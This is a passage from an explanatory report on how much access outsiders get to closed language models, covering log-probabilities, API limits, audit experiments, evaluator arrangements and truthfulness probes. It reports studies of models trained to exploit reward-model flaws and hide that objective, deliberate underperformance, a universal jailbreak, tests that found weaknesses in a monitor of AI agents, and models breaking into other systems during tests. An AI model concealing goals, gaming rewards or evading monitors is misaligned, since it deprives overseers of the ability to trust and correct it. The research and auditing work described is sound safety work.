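Outsiders can therefore sometimes use log-probabilities in place of hidden states. But Fedzechkina and colleagues recovered facts about images, not whether the model's answers were correct. They also trained their classifiers on thousands of labeled examples, and a customer would need similar data to do the same with a hosted model.

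### Distillation, safety and the cost of sending the numbers

Log-probabilities help a competitor distil a closed model by training its own model on the outputs. If the competitor sees the probabilities of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne as well as the answer "Canberra", it can train its model to reproduce those probabilities and not only the answer.

But distillation also works with text alone, so hiding log-probabilities makes it less efficient but does not stop it. The written reasoning that many models produce before an answer is probably more valuable to a copier than log-probabilities, because it shows how the model reached the answer. In February 2026, months before the dispute over Kimi K3, Anthropic alleged that others had used fake accounts to distil its models. Carlini and colleagues had written in their 2024 blog post that distilling a model was generally no cheaper than training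 one, but the accusations of 2026 suggest that this has changed.

Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding almost all technical details from its GPT-4 report. The safety argument is strongest for the weights, because an attacker who has them can remove refusals. It also applies to some extent to log-probabilities, which show someone trying to get past a refusal whether a new wording made the refusal slightly less likely, even if the visible answer stays the same.

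Data size is a problem mainly for hidden states and complete lists of logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one full list of logits takes about 400 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so a 500-token answer would come with 200 megabytes of logits, compared with about 2 kilobytes of text. For a model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the hidden states for the same answer would take about 130 megabytes at two bytes per number. A list of the top 20 log-probabilities is thousands of times smaller than a full list, so its size can't explain why a provider would withhold it.

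### What OpenAI and Anthropic return now

Fedzechkina and colleagues write that many leading APIs expose the top 20 logits, but OpenAI has become more restrictive with its best models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not return log-probabilities. Customers also can't set temperature or top_p, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, lists no change to these limits.

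OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that customers must leave out all three features unless they turn off reasoning, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. They can turn it off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI applied a similar rule to earlier models. In a thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports that most GPT-5 models rejected requests for logprobs with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", while GPT-5.1 still returned some logprobs.

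Reasoning also makes log-probabilities less useful. Once a model has written in its reasoning that Australia's capital is Canberra, it will give "Canberra" a probability close to 1 in the answer, even if the reasoning first went back and forth between two cities. The customer may not see that reasoning in full. A researcher can turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Luna to get log-probabilities, but the model then behaves differently from the one most customers use.

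Anthropic has also reduced customers' control over sampling. From August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 no longer accepted temperature and top_p in the same request, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped both settings and a third, top_k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A developer's post on the forum Devtalk, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, adds that the model hides its reasoning by default and returns a summary on request. OpenAI likewise introduced concise reasoning summaries with GPT-5.2. A summary can leave out hesitation that someone looking for errors would want to see.

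Fine-tuning is also becoming harder to get. OpenAI added new fine-tuning methods in May 2025 and, for its GPT-4.1 models, in June. Its changelog lists no comparable additions for the GPT-6 family, and *Deprecations*, its list of services due to end, has a section on self-serve fine-tuning. This suggests that customers will lose this way of changing a closed model's behaviour.

### Repeated sampling with fixed settings

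A customer who cannot get log-probabilities can still ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the counts depend on the temperature. The program divides every logit by this number before it computes the probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the most likely token more likely, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. In the three-token example about Australia's capital, with logits of 4, 3 and 1, the most likely token has a probability of about 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55% at a temperature of 2.

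| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.332 | 0.122 |

At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra would come up about 18 times in 20 draws instead of 14. A customer who doesn't know the temperature can't tell whether 18 matching answers reflect a confident model or a low temperature. The top_p setting can also distort the counts, because it removes the least likely tokens. At a top_p of 0.9, the model would never answer Melbourne, since Canberra and Sydney account for more than 90% of the probability.

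Fixed settings matter less when the customer only wants to rank answers by how doubtful they are. The same settings apply to every question, so answers that vary more are still probably the more doubtful ones. But if the provider sets the temperature so low that the model nearly always repeats itself, most questions will tie and the ranking will be of little use. The customer cannot raise the temperature to fix this, as someone with a downloaded model can.

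### Which methods work on a closed model

These limits decide which research methods an outside customer can use.

| Method | What it does | Access it needs | Can a customer use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from hidden states | Reading hidden states | No |
| Steering | Adds a chosen list of numbers to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour | Reading and changing hidden states | No |
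| Gradient methods | Calculate how a small change in the weights or input would affect the output | Weights | No |
| Token entropy | Measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token | Log-probabilities, ideally for all tokens | Only if the API returns them, and then usually only approximately |
| Repeated sampling | Compares several answers to the same question | Text, ideally with control over sampling | Yes, but the provider may fix the settings |
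| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | Text | Yes |

Token entropy shows how much a partial list can matter. The formula is

entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and p is the probability of each. It gives 0 if the model is certain and, with three tokens, 1.10 if all of them are equally likely. In the Canberra example it gives 0.71. A customer who sees only the most likely tokens has to guess how the rest of the probability is spread. That makes little difference when the visible tokens account for 99% of the total, but much more when they account for half.

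Kang and colleagues put methods that need only token probabilities in a separate grey-box category, but *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classes them as white-box, together with methods that need the weights. The white-box label used to understate what customers could do, but it is accurate in practice for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Ou and colleagues also tested 21 methods, and two of those that compare repeated answers performed best overall. Those two need only text, so customers may lose less from having no access to the internals than the three "No" entries in the table suggest.

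The other methods are still technically possible on a closed model. OpenAI can probe, steer and compute gradients on GPT-6 Astra as easily as a university can on an open model, and it can give selected outside evaluators more access than ordinary customers get. A provider could also run a probe on its own servers and return a single uncertainty score with each answer. This would add almost nothing to the cost and reveal far less than returning the hidden states. Customers could check the score's reliability on questions whose answers they already know.

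## A hidden-objective audit and the rules on access for outside evaluators

How much access outside evaluators need depends on what they are looking for. Anyone can look up the capital of Australia and see that "Sydney" is wrong, but asking a model about its goals may not reveal one that it denies having. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which reports an experiment in which four teams tried to find such a goal.

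### Four teams and a concealed goal

Developers often train an assistant with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models have flaws, and an assistant can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by training a model on invented documents that described 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and not to admit this when questioned. The model also exploited flaws it had only seen described in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general goal of scoring well with reward models, not just a set of habits.

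The teams did not know what the goal was or how the model had acquired it. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth, which could only use the model through an API, did not. The successful methods included prompting the model in unusual ways, searching the training data, and using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into features that a person can often interpret.

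The three teams with the weights also had the training data, so the result is weaker evidence for giving auditors the weights than it looks. A team that finds documents about flawed reward models in that data has most of the answer without examining any hidden states. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the API.

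A better experiment would give some teams only the weights, some only the data, some both, and some neither. That would take many skilled people, and nobody could take part twice, because they would already know the hidden objective.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator in *AuditBench* to address the shortage of people. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models.

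The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under test, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs per model, each single-tool figure below comes from 896 runs.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
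| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the hidden states towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Another language model wrote a varied set of prompts and passed all the results to the investigator.

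Five of the tools read or changed hidden states, and none of them matched the best text-only tools. They helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and with the weaker method for preventing confessions, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger method, they lowered it by three to four points. Honesty steering did badly partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which gave the investigator false leads.

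One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped find it. But when the model had to write the user's next message, it often invented a user who worked at Anthropic, presumably because its training conversations included such users. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

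These results don't show that hidden states contain less information than text. The text-only tools were no better than chat until another model supplied them with varied prompts. Three of the five internal tools used the same 50 generic prompts every time, which may reveal little about a behaviour that appears only around Anthropic staff. The investigator also missed evidence. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the inputs and outputs of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding. A more capable investigator might have made the connection.

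"Text-only" access also allows more here than it does for most customers. Many hosted chat services don't let a customer remove the conversation format or have the model write the user's side. An auditor limited to such a service may get a result closer to the 35.5% in the first row than to the 58% in the second.

Some other experiments support the case for internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which text-only access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than prompting did. The developer of a closed model has both versions, so an auditor could ask for this comparison. It may work less well on real problems, because fine-tuning for one narrow behaviour leaves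 clear traces, while the traces of a fault that develops throughout training may be more diffuse.

### The argument over black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the general case for deeper access before these experiments, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that an auditor who can only send prompts and read the replies has to guess which prompts will expose a problem. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to find out what answers it can give once it no longer refuses, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

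Rare behaviour is especially hard to find from outside. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance that an auditor sees it at least once in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or a little under 10%. A service with a million conversations a day would have about ten such cases daily. Internal access gives the auditor a way to look for the trigger directly, although it doesn't guarantee success.

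Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about how the developer built and tested the model, including its training data. The experiment by Marks and colleagues supports this at least as well as it supports access to the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for text-only audits. They need the least access, so they expose few of the developer's secrets. They also work on any model, however it was built, and their queries are easy to repeat. The paper also claims that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. An audit of the weights alone can't support that claim, because the product may also include filters and hidden instructions.

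That guarantee holds only for the inputs the auditor tried, on the version the auditor had. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure the results mean much outside the settings tested. But the paper claims only that text access is the minimum for an informative audit, and it leaves open when auditors need more. That position is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues want.

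Auditors sometimes don't get even the minimum access they need. The UK's AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release and found a universal jailbreak in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards regardless of subject. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. That test required only the right version of the system and enough time to send it text, not access to hidden states.

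### Access without a download

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They note that AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators need more time when they have deeper access, because they have to adapt their tools to the model.

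A developer can grant any of this without publishing the weights. For example, evaluators can work at the developer's offices on its computers. To the objection that a visitor could copy files or remember trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already handle this risk with background checks, escorts, document rooms and temporary accounts that expire automatically. These measures protect files better than ideas, since a visitor can still remember an unusual training method after leaving. They also take up staff time at the developer.

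Evaluators can avoid the visit by running experiments remotely. They send an experiment, such as training a probe, to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results. The weights stay on those servers, but the results can reveal parts of them, as Carlini and colleagues showed with log-probabilities alone. Hidden states would reveal much more, because anyone who sees a layer's inputs and outputs can try to train a copy of it. The developer can limit the leak by logging every query and returning only a summary, such as how often the probe was right.

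If the evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret too, the two sides can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs the test without showing either side the other's material. Charnock and colleagues consider enclaves promising but not yet practical for routine use, because enclaves need to become more efficient for large computations and all parties have to be online at the same time.

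Remote fine-tuning also carries the risk that an evaluator who learns how to remove a model's safeguards could misuse or leak that knowledge. To limit this risk, the developer has to rely mostly on choosing evaluators carefully and binding them by contract.

The third arrangement is to place evaluators inside the company for weeks or months. Embedded evaluators can follow up what they find, talk to the engineers and look at material they would not have known to request. They also learn the most about the company, and may unintentionally pass on what they know if they later review a competitor. The company can reduce this risk by separating them from colleagues who work with other developers and by withholding secrets they don't need, although the company's own staff decide which secrets those are.

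### European rules

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do so if a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the work and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to include hidden states. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

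These powers took effect in August 2026. They are stronger than any in the voluntary arrangements, because the developer can neither decline the evaluation nor choose the evaluator. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate any particular model before release, and Article 92 gives no rights to independent researchers the Commission has not appointed.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers outside evaluators in more detail. Signatories with the most powerful models promise to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They also promise to give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or other more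 innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues suggest what each might mean in practice.

| Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Text only | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| State of the art | Some internal signals, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
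| More innovative | Hidden states, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

If this reading is right, a developer can call text-only access appropriate and still comply with the Code, at least for a low-risk model. Someone would have to judge which row of the table applies to a given model, and the developer has an interest in choosing the first row. The table is only a proposal by researchers, and the Commission could read the Code differently.

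### The September pledges and the White House accord

In the United States, the 2026 commitments were voluntary. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to embed evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Both companies were under pressure because their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. The auditor is supposed to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems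 work as intended.

The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though they plan to meet regularly to develop standards. The auditor clause is therefore much weaker than the September pledges. A company could probably satisfy it by hiring a firm to run a few tests through an API, while employee-like access would include internal documents, training records and conversations with staff.

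### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the first arrangement of this kind on 15 October. Six employees of METR, the non-profit that had reviewed OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so METR seems to have gained a lot in the negotiations.

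Evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. For the same reason, METR staff on other projects with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when they really matter.

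This restriction could be a problem for anyone who wants to study hidden states, because reading them reveals the model's width, one of the architectural details that OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish. It may not be a problem for METR, since much of its work has consisted of testing what models do and checking a company's reasoning. But employee-like access of this kind doesn't necessarily include the access to internals that a university has with an open model.

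Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. It compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which had also tested gpt-oss, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, is contributing its AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. Anthropic says that evaluators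 should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is very large and may not depend on Anthropic, but it doesn't meet the standard that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can see some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. How much each assessor sees depends on an agreed scope. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

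| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
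| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The work lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Of the four projects, Goodfire's is the most clearly about hidden states. It also looks the least like an independent audit. thezvi thinks it resembles contract work, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

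Critics compared the scheme with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could reasonably deter an employee with bad news. Three former OpenAI safety researchers closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also see the terms as a retreat from the promise.

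OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful, and assessors get far more access than any customer, including to unreleased models and training records, but the critics are right that they don't have the access an employee has. None of the four projects aims to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, and messages and conversations would matter more for that than the weights.

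### What evaluators had done by December 2026

By early December, OpenAI's assessors had just begun, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. Most of the published results came from earlier or narrower arrangements. For a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said it had not had to leave out anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

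Evaluators have also published findings that a company would not have wanted. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. To find these faults, METR needed to see how Anthropic had reached its conclusion, but it did not need to read the model's hidden states.

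In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. On 20 October and 5 November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how time can limit even evaluators who work on site. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit first had two days at OpenAI, and six in total after two further invitations, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More days would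 have let the investigators check more of that work themselves. But as companies run more agents for longer, evaluators will have to rely on such reports more often and will need a way to tell which ones are likely to be wrong.

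## Truthfulness probes: detecting errors from hidden states

A model's hidden states can be used to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states from answers already labeled correct or incorrect. On questions like those in its training data, a probe often detects errors better than the model's own probabilities do. It is less clear whether probes detect errors in general or only some feature of the topic or wording that happened to accompany errors in the training data.

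### Fitting a probe

The researcher asks the model several thousand questions with known answers, marks each reply right or wrong, and records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, then calculates

p(wrong) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. As with a logit, w·h is the sum of the products of matching numbers in w and h. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

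Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers. When the model answers "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital, the state is (1.2, 0.4, 0.6), and when it answers "Canberra", the state is (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). Fitting starts with w and b at zero, so both answers get a 0.5 probability of being wrong. The program subtracts each prediction from the correct label (1 for wrong, 0 for right), which gives 0.5 for Sydney and −0.5 for Canberra. It multiplies each hidden state by this difference and adds the results to w, which becomes (0.55, −0.25, 0.10). The probability of being wrong is now 0.65 for Sydney and 0.47 for Canberra.

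After many such steps on thousands of answers, w might be (2, −1, 0.5) and b might be −1.

| Answer | Hidden state | w·h + b | p(wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | (1.2, 0.4, 0.6) | 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Canberra | (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = −1.5 | 0.18 |

A linear probe on a model with a width of 4,096 has 4,097 parameters, enough to fit accidental patterns in a few thousand answers, so researchers test it on answers it wasn't trained on. They usually also try several layers and keep the one that works best.

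### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They collected 30 answers from the model for each question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". A probe leaves the model unchanged, but they added an extra output for this prediction and fine-tuned the whole model, so their method is not strictly a probe. The table gives the AUROC for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters.

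| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictions also changed with information in the prompt. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the predicted probability that the model would answer correctly was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the probability to 78%.

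A model could predict fairly well whether it will answer a question correctly just by learning which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of equal size with different training data, using questions that only one of the two answered correctly. On average, each model's predicted chance of being correct was only about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right. The predictions may therefore have mostly reflected general difficulty. They are still useful for flagging doubtful answers, but because they are made before the model answers, they can't show whether it then names Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital.

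In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) judged statements instead of questions. They collected 6,084 simple true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and recorded a model's hidden states as it read each one. Their classifier, SAPLMA, is a small neural network, which can fit more complicated patterns than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorizing facts about the test topic. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% with Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking OPT directly, with a few examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

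SAPLMA could also rate a true statement above a more familiar false one. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the first phrase is common. SAPLMA estimated a 3% chance that the first statement was true and a 62% chance that the second was.

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, reaching 64% at the best layer. This test is closer to how someone would use a probe in practice. The classifier accepted too many plausible sentences as true. Accuracy rose to 71% after they used some of the labeled sentences to set a stricter threshold.

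### Where in the answer the signal is

A model often surrounds its answer with other words. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", whether the reply is correct depends only on "Hartford". Most earlier probes used the last token of the reply or of the question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues tried every token and layer in four models from Mistral and Meta with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found a strong signal of correctness at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The signal faded as the model wrote, then peaked at the tokens of the exact answer.

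The table compares linear probes at two positions with the best of six methods that use token probabilities or ask the model to judge its own answer. All figures are AUROCs.

| Model and test | Best method without a probe | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, common-sense reasoning | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
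| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, common-sense reasoning | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer always did best, but its lead over the next best method ranged from 4 to 33 points. For trivia on Llama 3, someone with only log-probabilities could have detected errors almost as well as someone with the hidden states. The comparison did not include methods that sample several answers.

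Orgad and colleagues then trained probes to recognize different kinds of error. The probes' AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions to which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Consistent mistakes seem to leave a weaker trace in the hidden states, and they are also the hardest to catch by asking the same question repeatedly.

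### Correct answers the model rarely gives

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* takes its title from a further experiment, in which Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose the one most likely to be correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" 20 times and "Canberra" 10 times. A majority vote would pick Sydney, but the probe would pick Canberra if the model's hidden states for that answer looked more like those for correct answers.

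Choosing answers this way raised Mistral's accuracy on all three tests. The gains were small when the model was usually right and largest when it was usually wrong or split between a right and a wrong answer, in some cases reaching 30 to 40 percentage points. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently give an incorrect one.

The largest gains partly reflect how the questions were grouped. A majority vote almost always fails on questions that the model usually gets wrong, so nearly any other way of choosing an answer would look good by comparison. The improvement in overall accuracy is better evidence because it covers all the questions. But the probe was trained on thousands of answers labeled right or wrong, and the model did not use those labels when it replied. Some of the gain may come from the labels rather than from information already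 in the model.

### What a probe may learn instead of truth

Suppose a test set combines 100 answers on chemistry, 80 of them wrong, with 100 on geography, 20 of them wrong. A probe that detects only the subject could give every chemistry answer the same high error score and every geography answer the same low one. Its AUROC would be 0.80, although it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either subject. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a milder version of this effect in a test of whether answers are faithful to a source text. The probe scored 0.894 on all tasks combined but averaged 0.859 on the tasks separately, because some tasks had more errors than others.

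Azaria and Mitchell guarded against this by testing on a new topic with equal numbers of true and false statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that this wasn't enough. They rebuilt the method on Meta's LLaMA 30B and got 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they negated the facts, for example by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing.

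One explanation is that the classifier had learned to detect whether the parts of a sentence belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do, so it would accept the sentence with or without "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but this raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

The choice of layer may explain some failures of this kind. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts at early layers had an AUROC near 0 on negated facts, meaning they scored the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. But Levinstein and Herrmann took their hidden states from near the end of the model, so an early layer can't explain their result.

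Wording can also mislead a probe without negation. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what kinds of capability a request calls for. On ordinary requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right 94% of the time, and a classifier that only counted words was right 83% of the time. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the classifier's to 39%. The probe had relied partly on wording, but it had also used information in the hidden states that word counts alone did not provide. These probes predicted required capabilities rather than correctness, but comparison with a text-only classifier is a useful check for any probe.

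In the broadest test across datasets, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, film reviews and mathematics, and tested them on the other nine. Most did better than chance, but rarely better than the model's own logits, which require no training data. The scoring was also lenient, because it counted a probe that ranked answers in exactly the wrong order as a success. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truth in several separate ways.

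### Training on more varied data

If a probe learns shortcuts from narrow data, more varied data should make those shortcuts less useful. For example, a probe whose training data includes negated statements can't succeed by checking whether the words belong together. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained only on affirmative statements. The classifier it proposes was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies, according to the paper's summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

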